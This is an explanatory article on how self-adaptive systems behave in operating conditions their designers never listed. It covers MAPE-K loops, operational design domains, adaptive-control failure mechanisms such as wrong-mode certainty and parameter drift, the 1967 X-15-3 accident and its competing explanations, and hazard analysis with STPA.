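# Safety of self-adaptive systems in operating conditions never seen at design time

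## Self-adaptive systems and the conditions their designers list

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour while it runs, so that it keeps meeting its goals. Simple examples are a web service that rents extra servers when traffic rises and an aircraft autopilot that changes its settings with speed and altitude. Engineers build systems this way because they cannot know at design time every condition a system will meet in use. But most self-adaptive systems select from settings, models and responses that people specified beforehand. The safety problem is how these systems behave in conditions that nobody listed, which they may eventually meet.

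Control engineers and software engineers both work on self-adaptive systems. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to the 1950s and the autopilots of high-performance aircraft. These aircraft flew in such a wide range of conditions that a controller with constant settings might have limited them to a small part of that range. Software engineers took up the subject about half a century later. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair by hand, and *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed systems that manage themselves under goals that administrators set.

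### The managing system and its loop

Weyns (2020) writes in the textbook *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* that self-adaptation has no agreed definition, and uses two principles to describe it. The first is external, that a self-adaptive system handles changes in its environment, its goals and itself with little or no human help. Internally, it consists of a managed system, which does the work users want, and a managing system, which monitors and adjusts the managed system. In Weyns's example, the managed system is a health service that passes patients' measurements to a medical analysis provider and calls a pharmacy or an alarm service when needed. The managing system tracks how often each outside provider fails and what it charges, and swaps providers to keep failures under a threshold at the lowest cost.

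The standard design for a managing system is the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge), which Kephart and Chess described in 2003. One example is the small radio network that Weyns and Andersson describe in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023). Its battery-powered nodes measure conditions such as temperature and the presence of people, and relay the data from node to node to a central gateway. The network should lose few data packets, and its batteries should last as long as possible. These aims conflict because a stronger radio signal loses fewer packets but drains the battery faster. Each node can transmit at minimum, medium or maximum power.

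In each turn of the loop, the monitor collects the current demand for data, the radio interference and the state of the nodes, and writes them into the knowledge, a store of data and models that all four steps share. The analyser estimates how well each of the three power settings would meet the goals under present conditions. The planner works out the steps needed to reach the best one, and the executor sends the new setting to the nodes. *ActivFORMS*, a 2019 work on engineering such loops, calls the connection for sensing the managed system a probe and the connection for changing it an effector.

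Suppose demand is 5 packets per second and interference is −5 dB (more negative is worse). Minimum power is enough, and the batteries last five to eight years. When demand rises to 20 packets per second, medium and maximum power are both enough. The loop selects medium, at which the batteries last three to five years instead of one to three. When interference then worsens to −20 dB, only maximum power is enough, and the loop cannot create a fourth setting.

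### The operational design domain

The set of conditions that a design covers is its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the usual definition from the standard SAE J3016: the conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving system, or a single feature of one. These include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles* sets out how to write an ODD as a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes. In its guidance, the University of York asks for evidence that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

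Weyns and Andersson extend the idea to any computing system and give it a formal shape. Let R be the requirements, B the constraints on the design and C the contexts in which the system should operate. Let u stand for the utility that the system delivers, meaning how useful it is in meeting its requirements. Then

ODD = {(u, c) : (u, c) satisfies R, B and C, with c in C and u in U},

where U is the range of possible utilities. Each pair is a working point, and the ODD is the region that the acceptable working points fill. For the radio network that region reaches 30 packets per second while interference lies between 0 and −10 dB, and narrows to 10 packets per second at −30 dB. Each power setting covers part of the region, and adaptation moves the network between the parts. Outside the region, Weyns and Andersson argue, adaptation has nothing to offer and somebody has to extend the design,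 which remains mostly human work.

On this account, every system has an operational design domain (ODD), even if its builders never wrote one down. A complete description of a real system's ODD is often impossible. Testing provides evidence only for the parts of the ODD that were tested, and a neural network may give usable answers outside its training data that nobody can guarantee. A condition can therefore lie inside the written ODD but outside the actual one.

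### Three ways for a controller to adapt

The radio network switches among stored settings. Control engineers call their version of this gain scheduling. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a simple look-up table that maps measurements of the environment to controller settings. Commercial autopilots choose settings this way, based on speed and altitude. The method needs a rigid relationship between what the sensors measure and how the machine behaves, and it doesn't check whether the new settings worked. Ice on the wings can change how an aircraft handles at a given speed and altitude, but the table will still return the same settings.

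Some adaptive systems hold a bank of models of the machine, each with a controller designed for it. The system runs the models in parallel and compares each one's prediction with the sensor measurements; the difference is called the residual. It then switches to the controller for the model with the smallest error by some criterion. Engineers use this method when the machine changes suddenly and by a large amount, because picking a ready-made model is faster than learning a new one. Many versions also fine-tune an adjustable model, which either starts from the selected model or runs alongside the bank.

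The remaining method, continuous parameter adjustment, is adaptive control in the narrow sense. At every time step an algorithm corrects its estimate of the unknown parameters:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × measurements × prediction error.

In an example from Landau and colleagues, a machine's output y follows the rule y(t+1) = −a·y(t) + u(t), where u is the command and a is an unknown number. The designer wants the output to follow y(t+1) = −c·y(t) instead. The command u(t) = −r·y(t) achieves this when r = c − a, so the algorithm needs to find only r, which it can do from the errors as they come in.

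The algorithm cannot detect that the rule has the wrong form. If the next output also depends on the output before last, through an extra term −b·y(t−1), no value of r gives the behaviour the designer wanted. Landau and colleagues call the underlying assumption the "fundamental hypothesis" of their field: for any possible values of the machine's parameters, a controller of fixed structure exists that meets the specification once its own parameters are right. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the basic theory likewise takes the form of the equations of motion as known and only their parameters as unknown. They call this an idealisation, and much later work tries to make adaptive controllers tolerate departures from it.

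Engineers usually allow less freedom than this where lives are at stake. The safety engineer Mario Trapp writes in Fraunhofer's *Understanding Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) that safety-relevant systems mostly confine adaptation to predefined modes and variation points, such as a choice of path-planning algorithms, each with a maximum speed and a minimum distance. The number of possible configurations is still huge, but engineers can specify which ones are in the set and rule out those that are inconsistent. Trapp accepts that any such system will fail in some situations, and wants an outer loop in which engineers learn of the failure and improve the design.

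### Five things that designers fix in advance

Whichever method they choose, designers fix five things before the system runs: the variables it monitors, the list of operating modes, the model of each mode, the available responses and the safety requirement. An operating mode here means a condition the designers listed, together with its model and response. An unanticipated condition is one for which the design has no fitting mode, model or response. Any of the five can be incomplete, not just the list of modes.

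The iced wing is a gap in the monitored variables. For a gap in the model, Landau and colleagues have a simulation in which the controller adapts a second-order model to a machine that is really third-order. The machine's natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second, and the controller recovers its performance after a transient, except for a fast oscillation that does not go away. The cause is the missing order in the model. (Filtering the data that feed the adaptation removed the oscillation, at the price of slightly slower adaptation.)

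A self-adaptive system can also face a condition that none of its available responses can handle. Weyns and Andersson consider a demand for 40 packets per second from their network, which none of the three power settings can supply. The designers might have to add a new mechanism, such as switching between radio settings. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, 2025) mentions small drones whose managing system has three strategies for safety: stabilise the aircraft, make it loiter, or land it where it is. All three are poor options if the battery is failing over a lake.

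The safety requirement is the easiest of the five to take for granted. Weyns's health service has goals for failures and cost. Neither covers speed, so an alarm service that always answers, but late, satisfies both. Adding a goal for response time means changing the managing system itself, and new goals often need new probes and effectors. Hezavehi finds a similar but wider gap in the research on run-time decisions, where most methods account for the benefit of an adaptation, some account for its cost, and very few estimate its risk.

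Researchers disagree about how far these gaps limit adaptation. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), by Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, surveyed 51 specialists on the question. Fifteen of them (29%) held that self-adaptive systems can deal only with anticipated change, mainly because a system cannot monitor a change that nobody anticipated (the gap in variables) and cannot handle a type of change that nobody built it for (the gap in responses). The other 36 (71%) thought that some unanticipated change is manageable, though many attached conditions, for instance that the change stays within certain limits or that the system can learn about it, perhaps with human support. Given these conditions, the two groups disagree less than the percentages suggest. The survey polled people who build prototypes, and it measured their opinions rather than the performance of systems.

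### Grades of "unanticipated"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word. The radio network can illustrate four quite different things that it covers.

The mildest kind of unanticipated condition is a known factor that goes beyond its expected range. For example, the designers planned for interference as far as −30 dB, but it reaches −40 dB. In a similar case from Weyns's textbook, a very popular story brings the news website Znn.com more requests than its design allows for, and readers conclude that the site is down.

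A new combination of known factors is harder to spot. A demand of 25 packets per second and interference of −28 dB are each within the network's range, but the network cannot deliver 25 packets per second at that level of interference. An ODD written as separate limits, with demand up to 30 packets per second and interference down to −30 dB, still includes this pair. The designer can exclude it by defining the ODD as a region of allowed combinations.

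Designers also fail to think of some factors, and only some of these affect the sensor data. If somebody parks a metal container between two nodes, packets go missing although the measured interference is low. No mode in the design describes containers, but the mismatch still appears in the data. Moving a node to another room leaves no such trace. Its packets arrive on time, its battery drains at the normal rate, and the network meets all its adaptation goals while reporting temperatures for the wrong room.

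In *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues report a similar scale, presented at a 2023 seminar of 30 researchers. It runs from new values of known variables, through updates of known components, to unknown events that the system is "ill-equipped to observe, represent or handle". They add that research so far has dealt mainly with unknown parameter values, and little with models that fail to describe the world.

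Much of the literature divides unknown situations into two classes, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), Dusparic and Cardozo describe known unknowns as situations that a system has not experienced but has mechanisms to reason about and react to. Unknown unknowns are those that neither the system nor its designers have foreseen. Garlan (2021), in *The Unknown Unknowns are not Totally Unknown*, calls this distinction "too crude". Garlan argues that for most systems there are changes that "first-order" adaptation does not handle directly but that "second-order" adaptation can address, given appropriate engineering. In Weyns's health service, for example, a second layer on top of the managing system could track the providers over time, detect that one of them tends to fail at certain hours,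 and instruct the layer below to avoid it then, even though no designer had listed that pattern of failures as a mode.

Garlan's argument is persuasive for a change of that sort, where the sensors already carry the evidence and the upper layer has something useful to alter. But "appropriate engineering" requires somebody to have foreseen the kind of change, if not the specific instance. A second layer that reads the same sensors does not help with the node in the wrong room. *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a 2026 roadmap for adaptive spacecraft, similarly assumes that a system able to adapt to a rich enough set of scenarios will probably adapt to related ones that nobody anticipated, though it acknowledges that this is not guaranteed. Others would put the effort into foresight. Martina Maggio argued at the field's annual symposium, SEAMS, in 2021 that the real challenge is to characterise the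 uncertainty in the first place.

### A delivery vehicle on wet ice

In a hypothetical example with assumed figures, a small delivery vehicle drives itself at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour). Its managing system monitors speed and the friction between tyres and road. Engineers express friction as a coefficient, the largest braking force the tyres can pass to the road divided by the weight resting on them, so a lower number means a more slippery surface. The designers listed three operating modes: dry road (coefficient 0.80), wet road (0.50) and snow (0.25). The coefficient is the model of each mode, and the response to each is a suitable way of braking. The safety requirement is that the vehicle stops before it hits an obstacle in its path.

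The vehicle drives onto wet ice, where the coefficient of friction is 0.08. The designers did not list wet ice as a road surface, but they did list friction as a factor, with an expected range that excludes 0.08. The vehicle measures friction with a sensor whose readings vary around the true coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.05.

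## What goes wrong when no listed mode fits

A missing mode can do harm in at least three ways. The managing system may settle on a wrong mode and assign it near certainty. A controller that adjusts its parameters continuously may push them until the control loop becomes unstable. Or the adaptation may compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices it until the system can compensate no further. Control engineers often cite the fatal 1967 loss of a rocket plane with an adaptive controller as an example of adaptation going wrong, though they disagree about how much the adaptation contributed.

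### Near certainty about a wrong mode

Suppose that the delivery vehicle's first friction reading on the wet ice is 0.08, exactly the true value. A standard way to choose among the three listed modes is Bayes' rule. The managing system starts with a probability for each mode, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, a measure of how well that mode predicts the reading. It then divides each product by the sum of all three:

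P(mode given reading) = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over the listed modes).

The division makes the probabilities of the listed modes add up to one, which is correct when one of those modes is the true one. When none of them is, the rule still divides all the probability among them.

If the sensor noise follows the usual bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance between the reading and the mode's coefficient in standard deviations. With equal priors and a standard deviation of 0.05, a single reading of 0.08 gives these results:

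| Mode | Coefficient | Distance z | Likelihood (perfect fit = 1) | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.003 | more than 0.999999999999 |
| Wet road | 0.50 | 8.4 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Dry road | 0.80 | 14.4 | 9 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The reading is about 6.5 trillion times as likely on snow as on a wet road (e^((8.4² − 3.4²)/2) = e^29.5). Yet snow fits badly, because on real snow the sensor would return a value this low only about once in 3,000 readings. The likelihood column shows this poor fit, but the division removes that information.

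Ice produces a higher calculated probability of snow than snow itself does. A perfect snow reading of 0.25 favours snow over wet road by e^12.5, or about 270,000 to one, while an ice reading near 0.08 favours snow by roughly e^29.5. Collecting more data makes this worse, because each further reading near 0.08 multiplies the odds by about the same factor. After four such readings, the calculated probability of snow is even closer to one, although their average lies 6.8 standard deviations from the snow value.

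Better priors don't help much. If the designers had made snow a million times less likely than wet road, say for deliveries in July, the odds after a single reading would still be 6.5 million to one for snow over wet road. A noise model that allows for occasional wild readings makes the result less extreme. With a Cauchy distribution of scale 0.05, which has much heavier tails than the bell curve, the probability of snow after one reading is about 81%. But after ten readings of 0.08, the odds of snow over wet road rise to about 36 million to one.

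A bank of models that selects the smallest residual has the same defect, even though it uses no probabilities. The residuals here are 0.17 for snow, 0.42 for wet road and 0.72 for dry road, so the bank selects snow. It would still select snow if every residual were ten times larger. Detecting this problem requires an absolute test of fit, which the section on detection covers.

Snow is the most cautious mode on the list, so there is some reason to choose it, but the choice is dangerous because the vehicle then relies on it to calculate stopping distance. A vehicle braking as hard as the surface allows stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. From 10 metres per second, that is 20 metres on snow and 64 metres on wet ice. If the road is wet ice and an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the managing system assumes snow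 and calculates a margin of nearly 10 metres, but the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

### Parameters that drift until the loop is unstable

For a controller that adjusts its parameters continuously, each set of parameter values is in effect a mode. If the machine's equations have a different form from the one the controller assumes, none of these modes fits. Landau and colleagues simulated such a mismatch, and the result was a small persistent oscillation. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the outcome can be far worse.

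Their designer assumes a first-order machine, whose output y responds to the command u as dy/dt = −y + 2u. The output should follow a faster reference model, dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the reference signal that the user supplies. The controller uses two adjustable parameters:

u = k_y·y + k_r·r.

Substituting this command into the assumed equation gives dy/dt = −(1 − 2k_y)·y + 2k_r·r. The right values are therefore k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. To find them, the adaptation changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the product of the error e = y − y_m and the signal that the parameter multiplies.

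The simulated machine has something extra in it. In the notation of control engineering, where s stands for differentiation with respect to time, its equation is

y = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u.

The second factor represents dynamics that the designer left out, such as an actuator that takes a moment to respond. It delays fast signals, which is easy to overlook because it passes steady signals unchanged and its own transients die out about 15 times faster than those of the assumed machine. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the machine's response lags by half a cycle, so a correction at this frequency pushes the wrong way.

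The adaptation supplies the growing gain. Suppose that the error contains a sinusoid, a·sin(ωt + φ), and that one of the signals in the controller contains a constant plus a sinusoid of the same frequency, b + c·sin ωt. Their product has an average of ½ac·cos φ, which in general is not zero. The adaptation integrates this product over time, so the parameter acquires a term

½ac·t·cos φ,

which grows for as long as the sinusoid lasts. The controller then multiplies the parameter by the signal again to form the command, and the sinusoid in the command grows too. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this operation has infinite gain, meaning that no fixed number bounds the ratio of its output to its input.

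The loop can then become unstable in two ways. One requires an input at the frequency where the machine lags by half a cycle (180 degrees). At that frequency, the growing sinusoid in the command reinforces the error that produced it. With the reference signal r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the oscillation and the parameters at first grew steadily, and within 20 seconds the system became violently unstable, although the parameters were still well inside the range that a linearised analysis gives as stable. When the researchers changed the signal to 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8.0t, for which the lag is only 133 degrees, the system showed no instability.

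The other route works at any frequency and needs only a persistent disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues held the reference at 2.0 and added d = 0.5 sin 8t to the output. The output seemed to settle into a small steady oscillation, but k_y drifted for several hundred seconds until the controller lost stability. (A disturbance of 0.5 sin 16.1t destabilized the system much sooner, by the half-cycle route.) A constant disturbance of 3.0 with the reference at zero caused the same slow drift to instability. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time but doesn't stop the drift.

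The drift is dangerous because the designer's model leaves out a stability limit. In the assumed equation, the loop is stable for any negative k_y, and a more negative value gives a faster return to the target. A short calculation with the extra factor included shows that the loop is stable only down to a k_y of about −17. To an engineer who watched only the output, the system would appear to have finished adapting.

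Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that the existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. They reasoned that every machine has dynamics that its model omits and is subject to disturbances. In the 1985 journal version, they softened this conclusion and accepted adaptive control where engineers could guarantee stability some other way, possibly by switching to a known stable backup controller.

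Karl Johan Åström, one of the founders of the field, published a commentary alongside the journal version. Åström accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain was only part of the problem, and emphasised the reference signal. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In the example, every pair with k_r = 0.5 − k_y produces the correct steady output, including k_y = −1 with k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −10 with k_r = 10.5. The data cannot distinguish between these pairs, so a disturbance can push the parameters along this line until they pass the stability limit. A reference that varies slowly enough, and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbance, would determine both parameters. For other cases, Åström summed up the advice in a common-sense rule, "don't fit a model to bad data", and suggested monitoring how informative the signals are, then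 adding small test signals or switching the adaptation off when they are not informative enough.

The two explanations are closer than they look, since Rohrs and colleagues also thought that strong probing signals might stop the drift. Åström's version is more useful to a designer because it identifies something to measure. However, the signals must be informative in a frequency range where the model holds, and an unanticipated condition can change that range. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how, over the following decade, researchers either required informative signals or modified the adaptive laws. One such modification is projection, which keeps parameters within set bounds. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later extended projection to a class of machines with unmodelled dynamics. The counterexample therefore applies to the unmodified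 algorithms of its time, but its mechanism remains a risk wherever a controller integrates an error that it cannot remove.

### Adaptation that hides a developing fault

Successful adaptation can also hide a fault. A controller that holds the output on target will compensate for a fault as it does for any other disturbance, so the output shows no sign of it. The signs appear instead in the controller's commands and gains, which people may not be watching.

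We assume that the delivery vehicle's healthy brakes, at full pressure, can slow it by 10 metres per second every second. A routine stop needs a deceleration of 2, so the controller applies 20% of full pressure. If the brakes lose half their effect, the controller applies 40% and the stop feels the same. In an emergency on a dry road, however, the tyres could support a deceleration of 7.8 metres per second squared but the brakes can deliver only 5, so the stopping distance grows from 6.4 to 10 metres. The worn brakes have lost some of what engineers call control authority, the range of effect that the actuators can still produce.

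The best flight record of this effect comes from the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller called the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviewed the controller's 65 flights and praised its tolerance of change. In a simulator, engineers varied the aircraft's aerodynamic properties until it was impossible to fly without the controller, but pilots still rated the handling as acceptable with it. The handling was also unaffected when technicians fitted a distorted tail surface and when, on a separate occasion, they coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental heat-shielding material.

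The same tolerance hid failures. Over the 65 flights, two persistent faults degraded the system's performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them, which he reported as a slight error in directional trim. Eight other electronic components failed, and only maintenance technicians found out. The system had two parallel channels, and when one was lost, the other could raise its gain to compensate. The MH-96 also cancelled the small trim changes that normally accompany lowering the landing gear or an engine that pushes slightly off-centre. NASA reports that pilots appreciated this but were somewhat uncomfortable about losing familiar cues. For example, they lost a cue to their speed because the stick felt the same and the aircraft responded the same way as it slowed for landing.

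NASA counted the unnoticed failures as evidence of reliability. That is fair for an aircraft that flew for about 12 minutes at a time and then went back to its technicians, but it would be less fair for a machine that runs for months between inspections, because a second fault could occur before anyone had found the first.

The X-15 could lose control authority suddenly. Its control surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. In simulator tests, the aircraft followed a small roll command closely, but a large one required the surfaces to move faster than they could, and the aircraft deviated from the command and slid sideways. The horizontal tail surfaces moved together to control pitch and in opposite directions to control roll, so a pitch command could use up all the available movement and leave none for roll. NASA describes two flights in which the aircraft briefly became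 uncontrollable in roll for this reason. It reproduces the record of one, in which a "rather modest" pitch command with some roll triggered the problem while the pitch gain was far too high.

### The loss of the X-15-3

In thick air, a small deflection of the X-15's control surfaces turned the aircraft sharply, but above the atmosphere the surfaces did almost nothing. The gain, the factor that turns an error into a deflection, therefore had to change during the flight. The MH-96 was built to make this change and, unlike gain scheduling, did so without measurements of the air.

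The X-15's adaptive control system worked by testing the limits of stability. A simple model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, which the system compared with the aircraft's measured rate. It multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. Because too high a gain makes such a loop oscillate, a unit called the gain changer could find the limit by raising the gain until a small oscillation began, at what NASA calls the critical gain. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, describe the system as engineered to operate "at the cusp of dynamic instability". When the surfaces lost effect, the oscillation faded and the gain changer raised the gain, even if nobody had listed that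 flight condition.

This design adjusted the gain using only the size of an oscillation, which other things could also change. Electrical noise, turbulence or frequent pilot inputs produced activity in the same frequency range, so the gain changer lowered the gain even when it was not too high. Slack in the mechanical linkage had the opposite effect during descent from high altitude. The gain should have dropped as the control surfaces became more effective, but the slack absorbed the small oscillation, and the gain stayed at its maximum until a larger disturbance occurred. NASA found that the system did not operate near critical gain most of the time. The pilots usually couldn't tell, and they preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere.

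On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force flew the X-15-3, the aircraft with the MH-96, on its 65th flight. The plan was to climb to about 250,000 feet (76 kilometres) and carry out a full schedule of experiments. One used a moving probe in a pod on the right wingtip, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Management had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment it did not consider critical to flight, according to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The times below come from their reconstruction.

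A B-52 bomber released the aircraft at 10:30:07, at 45,000 feet. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes and put noise on every data channel to the ground. Adams reported that warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments had come on. He then had to rock the wings for an experiment, and banked further than planned. The nose began to drift slowly to the right.

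At 10:32:28 Adams reported that the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted rotation, had disengaged. The small rockets that steer the X-15 in thin air were working only intermittently. The MH-96 normally switched these rockets on when its gain was high. NASA's 1971 account describes an electrical disturbance on another flight that lowered the gains until the pilot abandoned the automatic system and steered with the rockets by hand. The same sequence would explain the intermittent rockets on Adams's flight.

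The aircraft passed its highest point, about 261,000 feet, at 10:32:51. Adams switched to direct control of the steering rockets with the left-hand stick, and evidence indicates that he forgot the required step of disengaging the MH-96. His main attitude instrument had two modes with different meanings, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that he probably read it as if it were in the usual mode when it was in the other. Meanwhile, the flight controller on the ground told him that his heading was "real good" and, half a minute before the spin, that he was in "real good shape".

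At 10:34:01 Adams said he was in a spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the control surfaces began to swing between the limits of their travel at their maximum rate, in a limit cycle (a self-sustaining oscillation of fixed size). As the air grew denser, the loads on the airframe rose, and at 10:34:54 the aircraft began to break up. The accelerations had incapacitated Adams, who died either in the break-up or when the wreckage hit the ground.

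### Explanations of the accident

All accounts agree that the control system produced the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft, but they disagree about whether the adaptive part of that system caused it. NASA's 1971 review identified saturation as the main cause. According to the review, the demand on one axis after the spin left no control on the other, so the aircraft's motions persisted until they exceeded its structural limits. The review added that in the earlier roll incidents, large slow signals had saturated the electronics, so the gain changer could not detect the oscillation and raised the gain past its critical value. On this reading, the adaptation at least made such a failure possible.

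In a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky gave adaptation a larger role in the accident. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, with an automatic controller in place of the pilot, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading. The drift paused at about 15 degrees near the aircraft's highest point, and the aircraft then went into a spinning dive while the adaptive gains oscillated. The researchers concluded that the failure had changed the aircraft too much for the adaptive gains to compensate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure.

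The match with the accident is suggestive, but the 80% loss is an assumption, and an electrical disturbance may not act like a weakened tail surface on one side. Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded flight data were not available, and worked from the radio transcript. Their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. They describe their findings as sufficient conditions for a crash, so the actual conditions may have been different. Their journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is accordingly more cautious, describing how the controller "might have led" to the instability.

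The replacement controller succeeded against a simulated loss of control effectiveness. Its equations already include an unknown loss of this kind, along with the known limits on how far the control surfaces can move. The test therefore shows that a modern adaptive controller can handle a type of failure that its designers put in the model. It offers little support for the paper's claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, because the arcing also disrupted the pilot's instruments and the data reaching the ground.

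The NASA Engineering and Safety Center re-examined the accident using reconstructed flight data in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). The team found a wider set of causes, in which failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing precipitated the accident and that Adams had no reliable control while it lasted. They attribute the final oscillation to the MH-96, which was known to oscillate at or near maximum gain, and think disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

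In a 2017 analysis, Orr blamed the MH-96's oscillation on a latent error in the design of a filter, and found that the adaptation dynamics, meaning the automatic changes in gain, were not a cause. The error mattered only once the actuators had reached their maximum rate. The general mechanism is the same as in the Rohrs example. A control surface that can't keep up with its command lags behind it, and a filter adds more delay. Once the total delay reaches half a cycle, each correction feeds the oscillation. This can happen without any parameter drifting, and a controller with fixed gains can fail the same way.

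Orr's explanation fits the timing, since the surfaces were moving at their maximum rate during the oscillation, and it rests on better data than the 2008 simulation. However, Orr was the technical lead of the NASA review, according to ACGSC's *X 15 lecture agenda*, so the explanation is not an independent check on that review. It is also compatible with blaming the MH-96 as a whole, which contained fixed filters as well as changing gains. Present evidence that adaptation directly caused the break-up is weak. Many control engineers learned that it did, and Åström's lecture slides *Adaptive Control - A Perspective* (2018) still list the crash under disasters in the flight tests of early adaptive controllers.

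Adaptation may have done more harm earlier in the flight. If the arcing did lower the gains, the gain changer was treating electrical noise as a sign of too much gain, the only explanation its design allowed for, which is the same kind of mistake as in the snow example. Adams was very likely unable to recognise the control problem, because the controller cancelled many of the usual cues and he was probably misreading an instrument. But this part of the account is inferred from how the system behaved on other flights, and the accident can't show how often adaptive controllers fail. When Dennehy and colleagues reviewed it in 2014, it was the only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

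Almost three minutes before the spin, people on the ground had evidence that something was wrong. Their data had become erratic, and the aircraft's reported altitude and speed no longer agreed with radar. They also knew about the warning lights. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission on these indications. Aborting would not have required anyone to know that a probe was arcing.

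## Listing operating conditions and estimating what the list misses

Some conditions are missing from a design only because nobody did the work to find them. An environmental test on the ground, for example, might have exposed the fault in the probe that arced on the X-15-3. Designers can find many such conditions by working through their system methodically. They can also use operating records to estimate how often the system will meet a condition they have not found.

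### Attributes and values

Designers usually begin by writing the operational design domain (ODD) as a set of attributes, each with a few possible values. For the delivery vehicle, they might pick 12 attributes: road surface, precipitation, air temperature, ground temperature, road salt, slope, light, visibility, road type, traffic, load and tyre wear. The list includes load and tyre wear, which describe the vehicle itself, because a self-adaptive system also has to handle changes in its own state. Each attribute might have four values, which for precipitation could be none, rain, snow and hail.

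For a measured quantity such as friction, the values are ranges that should cover everything physically possible, not only what the designers expect. The lowest coefficient among the vehicle's three modes is 0.25, for snow. An extra entry for "below 0.15" would have no response at first, but the designers would see from the blank that they need one.

### Hazard analysis that includes the managing system

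Engineers use hazard analysis to find out which conditions are dangerous, which a table of attributes does not show. The analysis starts from the accidents they want to prevent and works back to possible causes. Older methods look mainly for broken components, such as a stuck valve. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the view that accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen while every component works as specified, as with the vehicle on wet ice.

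An STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. Next, they go through each command and ask whether it would be hazardous to give it, leave it out, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. For each unsafe command, they write at least one scenario that explains how it could come about, and they derive safety requirements from the scenarios.

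Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, adapted this method to systems with a MAPE-K loop. They found that all but one of the earlier hazard analyses for such systems looked for causes only in the managed system and assumed that the managing system adapts it correctly. Their diagram therefore includes the monitor, analyser, planner and executor as controllers, the knowledge they share, and the probes and effectors that link them to the managed system. Before looking for unsafe commands, analysts sort each adaptation into one of four types, and the type determines which failures they must consider.

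| Type | What designers can show in advance | Examples of failures to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The adaptation does not affect safety-critical functions | A probe takes so much processor time that a critical task stalls |
| I | Every option is safe in all conditions | The planner picks an option outside the safe set, or corrupted data change the set |
| II | Every option is safe under stated conditions | The monitor updates late, or the stored models are wrong or incomplete |
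| III | The options are unknown or unproven until run time | The fail-safe action comes late or not at all, or the goals conflict |

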